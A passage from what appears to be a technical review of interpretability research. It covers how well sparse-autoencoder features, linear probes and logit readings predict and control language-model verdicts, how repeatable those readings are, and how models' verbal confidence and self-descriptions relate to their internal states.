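Liu and Deng tested how well such projections predict real effects. They chose features whose decoder directions point to a coherent group of output tokens, ablated each one on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. As a control, they ablated a feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had no coherent group of tokens. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Its median effect was 0.8 to 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the control. The effect may be much smaller on an ordinary yes/no question, because this test used each feature at its strongest and measured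 a token it promotes.

### A feature that predicts a decision without controlling it

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) looked for decision features in three models that had to choose between their own knowledge and a false claim in the prompt. Each prompt described a situation in a named country and stated a social norm that contradicts the documented one. For example, a prompt set in Indonesia stated that people open gifts immediately, although the documented custom is to set them aside. The model then wrote its advice. The researchers counted the model as having resisted the false norm if two judge models found that the advice matched the documented custom. They recorded the features at the token where the answer starts, before the model had written anything.

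In Qwen-3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, a single feature predicted resistance with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 34 onward, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for a probe on the full state. The selection procedure chose the same feature in every fold. Before layer 30, no single feature scored above 0.61. The full-state probe also improved at about this depth.

The feature at layer 34 was active on 89% of the answers that resisted the false norm and 37% of those that followed it. Since Qwen resisted in 44% of all cases, these figures imply that it resisted about 65% of the time when the feature was active and 12% of the time when it wasn't.

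Arif and colleagues conclude that the feature signals that the model is about to depart from the stated norm, whether or not the norm is true. The feature was active on 60% of the prompts with a false norm and 19% of those with a true one, which could also suggest that it means "this claim is false". But among the true-norm prompts, it was active on 65% of the answers that departed from the norm and only 17% of those that followed it.

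They also switched features on and off in Qwen while it wrote 200 answers to prompts with a false norm. The table shows the results for the feature that marks resistance, one that marks compliance, and, for comparison, a random feature from the same layer.

| Intervention | Answers that resisted | Difference from random feature, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | |
| Resistance feature off | 46.2% | +0.2 (−2.2 to 2.8) |
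| Resistance feature on | 49.5% | +3.5 (0.0 to 7.0) |
| Resistance feature on, tripled | 49.5% | +4.8 (0.8 to 9.0) |
| Compliance feature off | 47.8% | +1.8 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Compliance feature on | 46.5% | +0.5 (−2.2 to 3.5) |

The features therefore predicted the response far better than they controlled it. Tripling a feature's activation produced no more resistance than switching it on. The difference from the random control feature grew only because tripling the control lowered resistance slightly. The edits changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers, so they did affect the output.

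Arif and colleagues attribute this to the response being spread over many directions at these depths, so that one feature can predict the response without controlling it. Later layers may also have overridden the edit with information from the prompt. Erasing the norm from its own token positions after layer 32 still had 64% of the effect on the margin that erasing it after the first layer had, so Qwen was still using information from those positions at the depth where the feature appears. Steering along the full-state probe's direction at the same layer would help distinguish these explanations. If that also failed, an override by later layers would be more likely.

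The results differed for the other two models. The best single feature reached an AUROC of 0.62 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.66 in Gemma-3-12B, all active features together reached 0.72 and 0.79, and the full state reached 0.78 and 0.83. Arif and colleagues describe the decision in these models as spread over many directions, but the full-state probe is linear, so it reads the decision from a single direction. The result shows that no single direction in these SAEs' dictionaries comes close to that one, though an SAE with a different dictionary might contain a better match.

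A similar gap between prediction and control appears in image recognition. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing one selected feature across a whole image lowered the classifier's margin by only 0.113 on average, compared with about zero for random features.

### Features that detect input and features that drive output

Some features may predict a verdict without affecting it because they detect something in the prompt, such as a word that often goes with the answer "No". Amplifying such a feature may only make the model behave as if that word had appeared again in the prompt.

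Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. They first apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction and take the 20 highest-ranked tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how far the best-ranked token from the list rises. With $r$ for that token's rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

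$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

In two Gemma-2 models, features from the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features from the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored highly on both. For example, one feature in an early layer of the smaller model was active on the word "primary", and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared.

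Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures. This is a problem for studying verdicts, because patching often starts to work at these depths. A feature there might represent "the second essay is better" without resembling any input word or promoting any output token. It could also affect where later layers attend, which Liu and Deng measure separately because a projection onto tokens cannot show it.

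For a verdict, it is more informative to amplify the feature on balanced questions that were not used to select it and measure how the margin changes. Swapping the order of the options then helps show what the feature represents. A feature that promotes the letter "A" should switch off when the preferred essay moves from A to B, while a feature for the preference itself should stay active. A feature that detects some phrase in the essay would also stay active, so the investigator needs items that contain the phrase but lead to the opposite verdict.

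### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and the missing part may matter to the decision. In the cultural study, the reconstruction error was larger than the variation in the state between prompts at almost every layer in Llama and Gemma. The differences between decisions were therefore small compared with this error, which probably explains why all the active features together predicted resistance less well than the full state.

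Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a way to judge what the reconstruction loses. They replace a layer's state with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and use the change in next-token predictions to calculate an upper bound on the original model's error. In Llama-3-8B, later layers gave much tighter bounds because the reconstruction was better and the remaining layers amplified its errors less. In GPT-2 Small, the bounds differed little between layers, so the advantage of later layers doesn't hold for every model.

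Their bound concerns average prediction over ordinary text, and a reconstruction can predict well on average but still change a close verdict. A direct check is to insert the reconstruction at the decision position for every item and count the changed verdicts. If 12 out of 100 change, the features alone do not reproduce the model's decision on those items. The projection of the error $h - \hat{h}$ onto the difference between the option vectors can also be listed alongside the feature contributions. If it is larger than every feature's contribution, the decomposition hasn't explained much.

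### Good scores without a trained network

A more basic worry is that SAEs produce neat-looking features from almost anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with randomized weights. In many settings, the features received label scores similar to those from trained models, although a random network has learned nothing. They suggest that text itself is sparse, since most words are rare, and that a random network largely preserves this sparsity. A feature that is active on a single word is easy to label whether or not the network has been trained.

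Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact but kept parts of the SAE random. In one version, they froze the feature directions at their random starting values. In another, they froze the encoder, so chance determined which inputs could activate each feature. Averaged over standard tests, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge.

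A third version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random start stayed at 0.8 or above. This leaves plenty of room for learning, because a direction that starts unrelated to a concept can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial states from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common. An SAE could easily miss a direction that a model uses for an unusual kind of decision. Failing to find a decision feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such direction.

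Good general scores are therefore weak evidence that a particular feature belongs to the model's own computation. Features can still be useful for studying a verdict, because there they have to pass a more specific test, which is to predict this model's answers on new items and change those answers under intervention. Heap and colleagues also found one clear difference between trained and random networks. Features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens in trained networks, but stayed tied to one or a few tokens in random ones. An investigator can run a similar control by repeating the whole search with an SAE whose directions are random. If the best feature from that SAE predicts the verdict equally well, then the trained feature's predictive success is not evidence that it is a unit of the model.

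### Fragile steering

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's demonstrations of feature steering with open SAEs for Llama 3.1. Basic steering worked, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. SAE features were also much less effective than prompting on AxBench, an earlier benchmark for steering methods.

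Arad and colleagues reply that earlier studies used the wrong features. After they removed features with low output scores, the AxBench score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.546, compared with the 0.191 that the benchmark's developers reported. Filtering accounts for only part of that difference, because their unfiltered features already scored 0.293. At layer 31, filtering raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. Prompting scored about 1.07.

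Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, report more encouraging results for moral judgments. They calculated a direction for each of five moral concerns, such as care or loyalty, by comparing a model's states on different scenarios. They then selected the SAE features closest to each direction, and steering with the sum of those features shifted the model's judgments predictably. But a sum of features chosen for their similarity to a direction will resemble that direction, so the result supports steering with groups of features more than treating any single feature as a unit.

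For a forced choice, researchers should test several strengths, including values within the feature's normal range, and report the effect at each one. An effect that appears only at ten times the normal activation is weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary runs.

### Probes that match or beat features

A simple probe is usually better than SAE features for predicting a known label. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Their SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. They chose an SAE probe on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no consistent gain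 when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

Peng and colleagues explain the gap by noting that an SAE computes its features from the state, so the features cannot contain more information about a label than the state does, and they usually contain less because reconstruction is imperfect. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports a similar gap on artificial data whose true features are known. The best SAE reached an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of about 0.88, while trained probes averaged 0.974. The comparison favours the probes in one respect, since they learned from the true labels and the SAE learned without labels.

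### What a feature adds to a probe

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that all of them concern concepts the researcher had already named. They think SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. A probe trained on a judge model's verdicts gives one direction and a score. The SAE features that best predict the same verdicts might include one for long answers, one for a confident tone and one for numbered lists, none of which the researcher needs to have suspected beforehand.

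Kantamneni and colleagues are less convinced that this requires an SAE. They used feature labels to find spurious patterns and mislabeled items in their datasets, then obtained similar results with simpler methods. Features did make it easier to examine the parts of a classifier. On two tasks, dropping features whose labels looked irrelevant raised the AUROC on shifted test data by 0.024 and 0.052, but they concluded that a third task needed all eight of its original features.

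Another advantage of SAE features is that they do not depend on any one label. Arif and colleagues could therefore measure the same Qwen feature under true norms, false norms and no norm, and rule out the obvious interpretation of it. A probe can also transfer between conditions, as theirs did, but it starts from the label its trainer chose. A sensible approach is to use the SAE to suggest a concept, then test it by changing that concept in the prompt and training a probe for it on new questions. If a judge seems to favour numbered lists, for example, the investigator can add and remove the numbering while keeping the text the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

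## How far an internal reading repeats

A model asked the same yes/no question twice may answer "Yes" once and "No" once, even though its verdict margin was the same both times. Internal readings can therefore look more dependable than the model's answers, mostly because of how a program picks the answer token. The readings also change under some conditions, such as when the options are reordered or a new SAE is trained.

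### Where the randomness enters

With fixed weights and a fixed prompt, an internal reading is the same on every run, apart from rounding differences. Randomness enters only after the model computes the logits, when the program draws a token according to the probabilities.

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "No" 30%, two draws differ in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases, but the log-odds margin is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 each time. Even a majority vote over five draws comes out "No" 16% of the time, so two such votes disagree in 27% of cases.

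Greedy decoding (temperature zero), which always picks the most probable token, would print "Yes" every time. Someone with access to the token probabilities could read the 70% directly. Both results repeat as well as a reading from layer 20 does, so any reading that involves no sampling has this advantage, whether it comes from inside the model or from its output.

An internal reading can also vary because of randomness in the text the model has already written. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) studied judge models that write brief reasoning and a confidence score before their verdict in *Will the Judge Flip?*. Sampling that text would make the state at the decision position differ from run to run. They instead used greedy decoding, saved the tokens and replayed them to record the states.

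### Rounding and batch size

Runs can still differ under greedy decoding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation users see to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits its sums. An identical batch gives identical numbers, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

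Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the researchers replaced the operations whose results depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a test with a smaller model, the replacement increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

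A one-token verdict is much less exposed to this problem than a long reply, because a near-tie can occur at only one token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example of a near-tie in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another run of the same prompt they had 46.64% and 46.65%. The gap between the two words' logits was 0.125 in the first run and about zero in the second. The model was running in BF16, a common 16-bit number format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit could explain the change.

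A change of that size would not affect a verdict with a margin of 3, but it could affect the settling layer. In the earlier eight-layer example, the margin at layer 2 was 0.1, so lowering it by 0.125 makes it negative and moves the first match from layer 2 to layer 4. The lasting match stays at layer 4 because a change of 0.125 is too small to reverse the sign of any margin from layer 3 on.

Higher precision removes most of this variation. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. For the two models that do not write long reasoning, the standard deviation in BF16 was below 2 points. The researchers recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run.

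Fixing the batch problem on one type of chip doesn't make results match across different types. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that makes them match by restricting the arithmetic to operations that follow a common standard. Most studies of verdicts don't need this, because it is usually enough to use one machine and one batch size, compute the margins in FP32, and count the items whose margin is small enough for rounding to matter.

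Shaik and colleagues checked for such changes by giving each of their four judges the same 100 pairs of answers again, in the same order and under the same settings. No verdict changed, but with only 100 pairs per judge, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%.

### Refitting a probe

A linear probe with a penalty on large weights usually has a single best solution for a given set of items, so refitting it on those items gives the same probe, whatever the random seed. Variation between probes comes from training them on different items.

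Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated their comparison of 50 judges on eight benchmarks with a second seed. The accuracies changed by at most 0.035, and results for the 400 judge-benchmark pairs correlated at 0.97 between seeds. Average probe accuracy went from 0.721 to 0.727, and verdict accuracy from 0.577 to 0.576. So the verdicts were at least as repeatable as the probes, including on LLMBar, where the verdicts were wrong more often than right. A single fixed seed controlled data splitting and subsampling, so the replication probably understates how much a new set of questions would change the results.

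Two probes that are each 85% accurate can disagree on as many as 30% of questions if they get different ones wrong. Anyone who uses a probe's output for individual questions should therefore refit the probe several times and report how often the refits agree.

The layer where a probe scores highest is less stable than the probe's accuracy. With 200 test items and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. If layer 18 scores 86% and layer 23 scores 84%, a new sample could easily reverse their order.

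A coarse measurement can also make a result look more stable than it is. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that causal decision depth held steady across three seeds, but they measured at only ten depths, so a shift of two layers in a 40-layer model might not show up.

### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

A trained SAE always gives the same activations for the same state. Training it again from different random starting weights produces a different dictionary, even with the same data in the same order.

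Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many features two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) share. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

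Many of the unshared features are interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in the titles of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature's label predicted well where it was active. The feature assigned as its match in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words. An investigator with only the second SAE would have had no sign that the first feature could exist.

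Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Around half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about one in ten reappeared in 5% or fewer. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the models and dictionary sizes differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose and a strict count, which makes such differences easier to interpret.

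Even matched directions are only approximately the same. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so they can contribute quite different amounts to a verdict margin.

Features that recur also tend to have a larger effect on the model's output. In the GPT-2 experiment, removing stable features damaged next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels mentioned a fragment of a word for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. A feature that affects the verdict is therefore more likely to be stable, though the experiment measured prediction on ordinary text, not verdicts.

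Unstable features may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that together these features cover much the same region of the state space in every SAE, so different SAEs may be describing the same region with different features. In a test with artificial data, the researchers placed 20 known directions in a single plane and left 80 others spread out. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, while the features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So if a decision feature is missing from a second SAE, the next step is to test whether several of that SAE's features together predict the verdict as well as the original feature did.

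In SAEs that use the classic sparsity penalty, 81% of features were stable, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs, but they explained less of the variance in the states (83% versus 89%). Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%.

Stability also separates trained models from ones with random weights, which label scores often fail to do. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred, although many still had convincing labels.

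Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so these SAEs are not independent replications. Agreement between two of them may overstate how well their features would recur with a different seed.

### Option order and wording

Swapping the order of two options doesn't change a question's content, but it can change an internal reading far more than rounding does. When Shaik and colleagues reversed the order, the four judges that had given identical verdicts on a second run changed their preferred answer on 19 to 47 of the same 100 pairs, so testing only repeated runs would have overstated the judges' consistency.

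Shaik and colleagues then tested whether the state just before the first verdict predicts such a flip. They trained linear probes on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, using the second order only to identify the pairs whose verdict flipped. For comparison, they tried to predict flips from simpler signals: the verdict margin, the judge's stated confidence, the option the judge chose and the answers' lengths. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC.

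| Judge | Pairs that flipped | Margin only | All simple signals | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.657 | 0.668 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.743 | 0.776 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.518 | 0.508 | 0.621 |

The probes did better than the simple signals for every judge, partly because they detected which option the judge was about to pick. Among pairs with the same first choice, the probe's AUROC for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.850 to 0.785, though the simple signals fell further, to 0.660. The probes also worked on a second benchmark without retraining, with AUROCs of 0.685 to 0.853.

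A margin measured in only one order cannot separate the model's preference for an answer from its lean toward a letter. In the earlier forced-choice example, a margin of 2.1 in favour of "A" combined a preference of 0.6 with a lean of 1.5 toward "A", so the model picked "A" again after the answers were swapped. If the preference were 1.5 and the lean 0.6, the first margin would still be 2.1, but the margin after the swap would be 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, and the model would keep its preferred answer. The internal state that produces the margin may hold the preference and the lean separately.

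The result shows that the states contain information about coming flips, but it doesn't show that the judges use it. For Llama and the smallest Qwen model, the prediction is too weak to rely on for individual pairs. Running both orders remains the better test. When there are too many pairs to run them all twice, a probe might help choose which ones to repeat, but the study did not test how much work this would save.

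Wording can shift a reading in a similar way. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a medical prompt where "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" are equivalent replies. One wording of the prompt might give them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and another 0.20 and 0.40. If "routine follow-up" has a probability of 0.25 in both cases, the margin of "urgent review" over it falls from 0.59 to −0.22, which looks like a changed verdict. Adding the probabilities of the two equivalent replies gives 0.60 and a margin of 0.88 under both wordings.

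Combining equivalent replies shows whether a rewording has changed the model's answer or only its choice of words. In Dixon's experiments with two models, the combined readings were largely stable under paraphrase but still depended on the order of the evidence.

### A new model version

A new version of a model has different weights, so every internal state may differ. The hard decision layer and the tuned lens mostly carried over after fine-tuning, but a developer may change a model much more between versions than fine-tuning did in those studies.

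The best check is to run the same questions through both versions of the model, then apply the old probe and a newly fitted one to the new version's states. If only the new probe works, the information is probably still there in another direction. If neither works, the new version may not represent the information in a form that a linear probe can read.

### A repeatability protocol

The first step is to record everything that should stay fixed. Shaik and colleagues list the exact model revision, the prompts, the rules for extracting a verdict from the text, and the data split. For internal readings, the list should also include the number format, batch size, chip type, software versions, token position, list of option tokens, and the exact lens or SAE.

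The second step is to change one thing at a time and report each result separately.

| What to change | How | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Run each prompt alone, then in a large batch | Largest change in margin and number of changed verdicts |
| Training items | Refit the probe on at least 20 resampled sets of questions | Range of accuracy and agreement on single items |
| SAE seed | Repeat the whole feature search with a second SAE | Held-out AUROC in each SAE and similarity of the best features |
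| Option order | Run every question both ways | Share of changed preferences and settling layer in each order |
| Wording | Write at least five paraphrases in advance | Median and range of settling layers for each question |
| Model version | Run the same questions on both versions | Changes in verdict, margin and settling layer |

Repeated runs of the same prompt don't count as new evidence. If a model's decision settles at layers 19, 21, 22, 24 and 27 for five paraphrases of a question, the mean is 22.6 with a standard error of about 1.4 layers. Running each paraphrase ten times gives 50 numbers, and treating them as independent would wrongly reduce the standard error to about 0.4.

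The same problem can arise with models. The 50 judges in Mukherjee and Sitaram's study belong to 21 families, and models in one family tend to resemble each other. Treating the judges as independent gave an average gain from probes of 0.117, with a 95% interval from 0.105 to 0.129. Resampling whole families gave an average of 0.108, with a wider interval from 0.089 to 0.127.

The third step is to make a change that should alter the reading, such as replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney". This is needed because a faulty probe that outputs "Yes" for every question would pass all the stability tests in the table, as would a lens that fails until the last layer and so always puts the settling layer there. Dixon likewise tested omissions and contradictions in the evidence as well as paraphrases.

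The repeatability of a settling layer can be judged by comparing its spread between questions with its spread between wordings of the same question. If the standard deviations are 4 layers and 3 layers respectively, differences between questions account for 16/(16 + 9) = 64% of the variance. If they are 1 and 3, the share is 10%, and a single reading is weak evidence of whether one question settles earlier than another.

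If the model's decision settles at the same layer for every question and every wording, the reading is perfectly repeatable but cannot distinguish between questions. That layer may be a property of the model, as layer 25 may be for the Qwen model in *The Hard Decision Layer*, or an artifact of the lens.

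## How verbal answers vary and what asking changes

A model's verbal answer can be a verdict, such as "Yes" or "No", or an account of that verdict, such as "I'm 90% sure" or "I chose B because it was more detailed". The model computes the account later, from a longer text that usually includes the verdict. The account can therefore change while the verdict stays the same. The model can also give the same account every time without describing how it reached the verdict.

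### How much accounts vary between trials

Sampling makes any written reply vary, but some questions produce more varied replies than others. In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) asked a Gemini model twelve questions, 30 times each in fresh conversations. Four asked about the model's own experience, four were open philosophical questions, and four had a checkable answer. Balani and Panda used a language model to reduce each reply to a short claim, then measured how similar the claims were in meaning by averaging the cosine similarity of all 435 pairs per question. Their instability score is 1 minus that average.

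The score averaged 0.343 for questions about the model's experience, 0.192 for philosophical questions and 0.105 for questions with checkable answers. This suggests that models describe themselves less consistently than they answer other questions, but the evidence is weak. Only the self-descriptions followed a prompt telling the model to attend to its own processing, so that prompt may have caused some of the variation. The score also counts differences in phrasing. A question about a piece of code scored 0.187, slightly above the 0.181 for the question about free will, although all 30 replies about the code were correct.

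Confidence ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to the answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding approval, criticism or irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised the confidence models stated. The ratings became less closely related to the models' token probabilities, and instructing the models to match those probabilities made no significant difference.

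If a new wording changes both the model's answer and its confidence rating, it is hard to tell whether the rating itself is unstable. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by keeping each of 99 trivia questions and the model's original answer fixed, then asking for the confidence rating again in two equivalent wordings.

### Stable accounts that fit other models equally well

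Some self-descriptions are very stable. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour on nine sets of tests, counting versions with and without reasoning as separate models. In one test, a user objects to a model's correct answers to exam questions. The researchers record how often the model gives in on each subject and ask it to predict those rates.

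Two halves of the repeated predictions agreed closely (split-half reliability of 0.8 to 0.95), but the predictions' accuracy was much worse. The table shows how well different sources predicted a model's measured behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
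| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time on every subject. That answer is repeatable, but it doesn't show on which subjects the model gives in most often. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27).

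On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that "would you" prompts models to state a policy, while a question about other agents prompts them to estimate a frequency.

These results are strong evidence that a self-description can be repeatable without being valid. However, they concern how often a model behaves in a certain way across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar point out that no single run of a model contains such a rate, whereas the run that produces an answer may contain information about that answer. A model might therefore describe a verdict it has just reached more accurately than it describes its general tendencies.

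### What a confidence rating tracks

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model computes its confidence only when asked or has already stored it. They showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to pick a confidence class. They then steered the model's state at one token position at a time, along a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases.

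Steering the line break just after the answer changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the rating, had the largest effect at layers 30 to 35. Steering the token after the line break had no effect. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so the model had already stored information that affects the rating by then.

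Swapping states between questions supports this explanation. When Kumaran and colleagues copied the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell. Copying between two high-confidence questions had a smaller effect, so the state carries some information about confidence as well as the content of the answer. But when they corrupted the answer tokens and restored only this state, the rating recovered only partly, so other parts of the computation probably contribute too.

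Steering the position that produces the first token of the answer did not affect the rating. In a forced choice, that is the decision position. Someone studying how firmly a model holds its verdict should therefore save the state just after the answer as well as the state at the decision position.

A model's stated confidence may better predict whether it will stand by an answer than whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a model answers a question and rates its confidence without being told that it will later choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format, the rating's AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the later choice than for correctness. The AUROC of the answer tokens' probabilities did not differ reliably between the two.

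This gap alone proves little, because it would also appear if the rating were a rough estimate of correctness and the model abstained whenever the rating fell below 60%. The rating would then predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly. The study therefore removed the part of each rating that the token probabilities could predict. In four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

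According to the study, the rating partly reflects the model's commitment to its answer, separately from the evidence for that answer. Another explanation is that the model misjudges how likely it is to be correct and uses that estimate for both the rating and the choice. Either way, a high rating is better evidence that the model will keep its answer than that the answer is right.

In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the model's internal state just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for the two kinds of rating and the token probabilities combined. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The probe for the later choice reached 0.68 at the last token of the question, before the model had answered. Most of the information about commitment therefore appeared with the answer, before the prompt offering the choice.

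### What a rating question does to the state

Once a question is in the conversation, it can affect everything the model computes afterwards. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured this effect on four affective states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. These states are not verdicts, so the results don't show how far a question would move a verdict margin. The results are still useful because few other studies have measured an internal state both before and after asking about it.

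The study covered eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. For each state, Martorell and Bianchi trained a probe on replies written under opposite instructions, such as to sound happy or sad. After every turn, they asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9, for instance how happy it was. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question could not affect later turns.

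They read the probe over the model's reply before the question, and again at the first token of its answer. As a control, they read it at the start of the model's next reply in the same conversation without the question. Compared with this control, the rating question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply moved it by the same amount.

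The size of the shift therefore doesn't depend on asking about feelings. Both questions required a single-digit answer, while the control position came just before ordinary prose, so format may explain much of the shift. The probe detected little of the earlier state. The median correlation between readings at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies was 0.50, compared with only 0.12 between the start of the rating and the start of the next ordinary reply.

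The ratings were also more closely related to the state after the question than to the state before it. Eight models and four states gave 32 pairs to test. Before the question, the rating and the probe had a significant positive association in 13 pairs, and in those pairs the probe explained 2.0% of the rating's variance on average. After the question, 19 pairs had such an association, with an average of 13.6%. Both averages leave out the pairs without a significant positive association, so they overstate the typical relationship. The later reading also comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to write.

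However, steering along a probe's direction moved the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 pairs, so the ratings were not arbitrary and the models do use these directions to produce them. Martorell and Bianchi compared this effect with that of random directions only in the two smaller Llama models, so the control was limited. In four of the eight pairs from those models, the probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 random ones.

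The ratings were also not specific to the states they were meant to describe. A rating was most strongly associated with its matching probe in only 9 of the 32 pairs, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. It also had a correlation-like association of 0.27 to 0.38 with the model's rating of the user, nearly as strong as with its rating of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44). Larger models' ratings did not track the earlier state any better.

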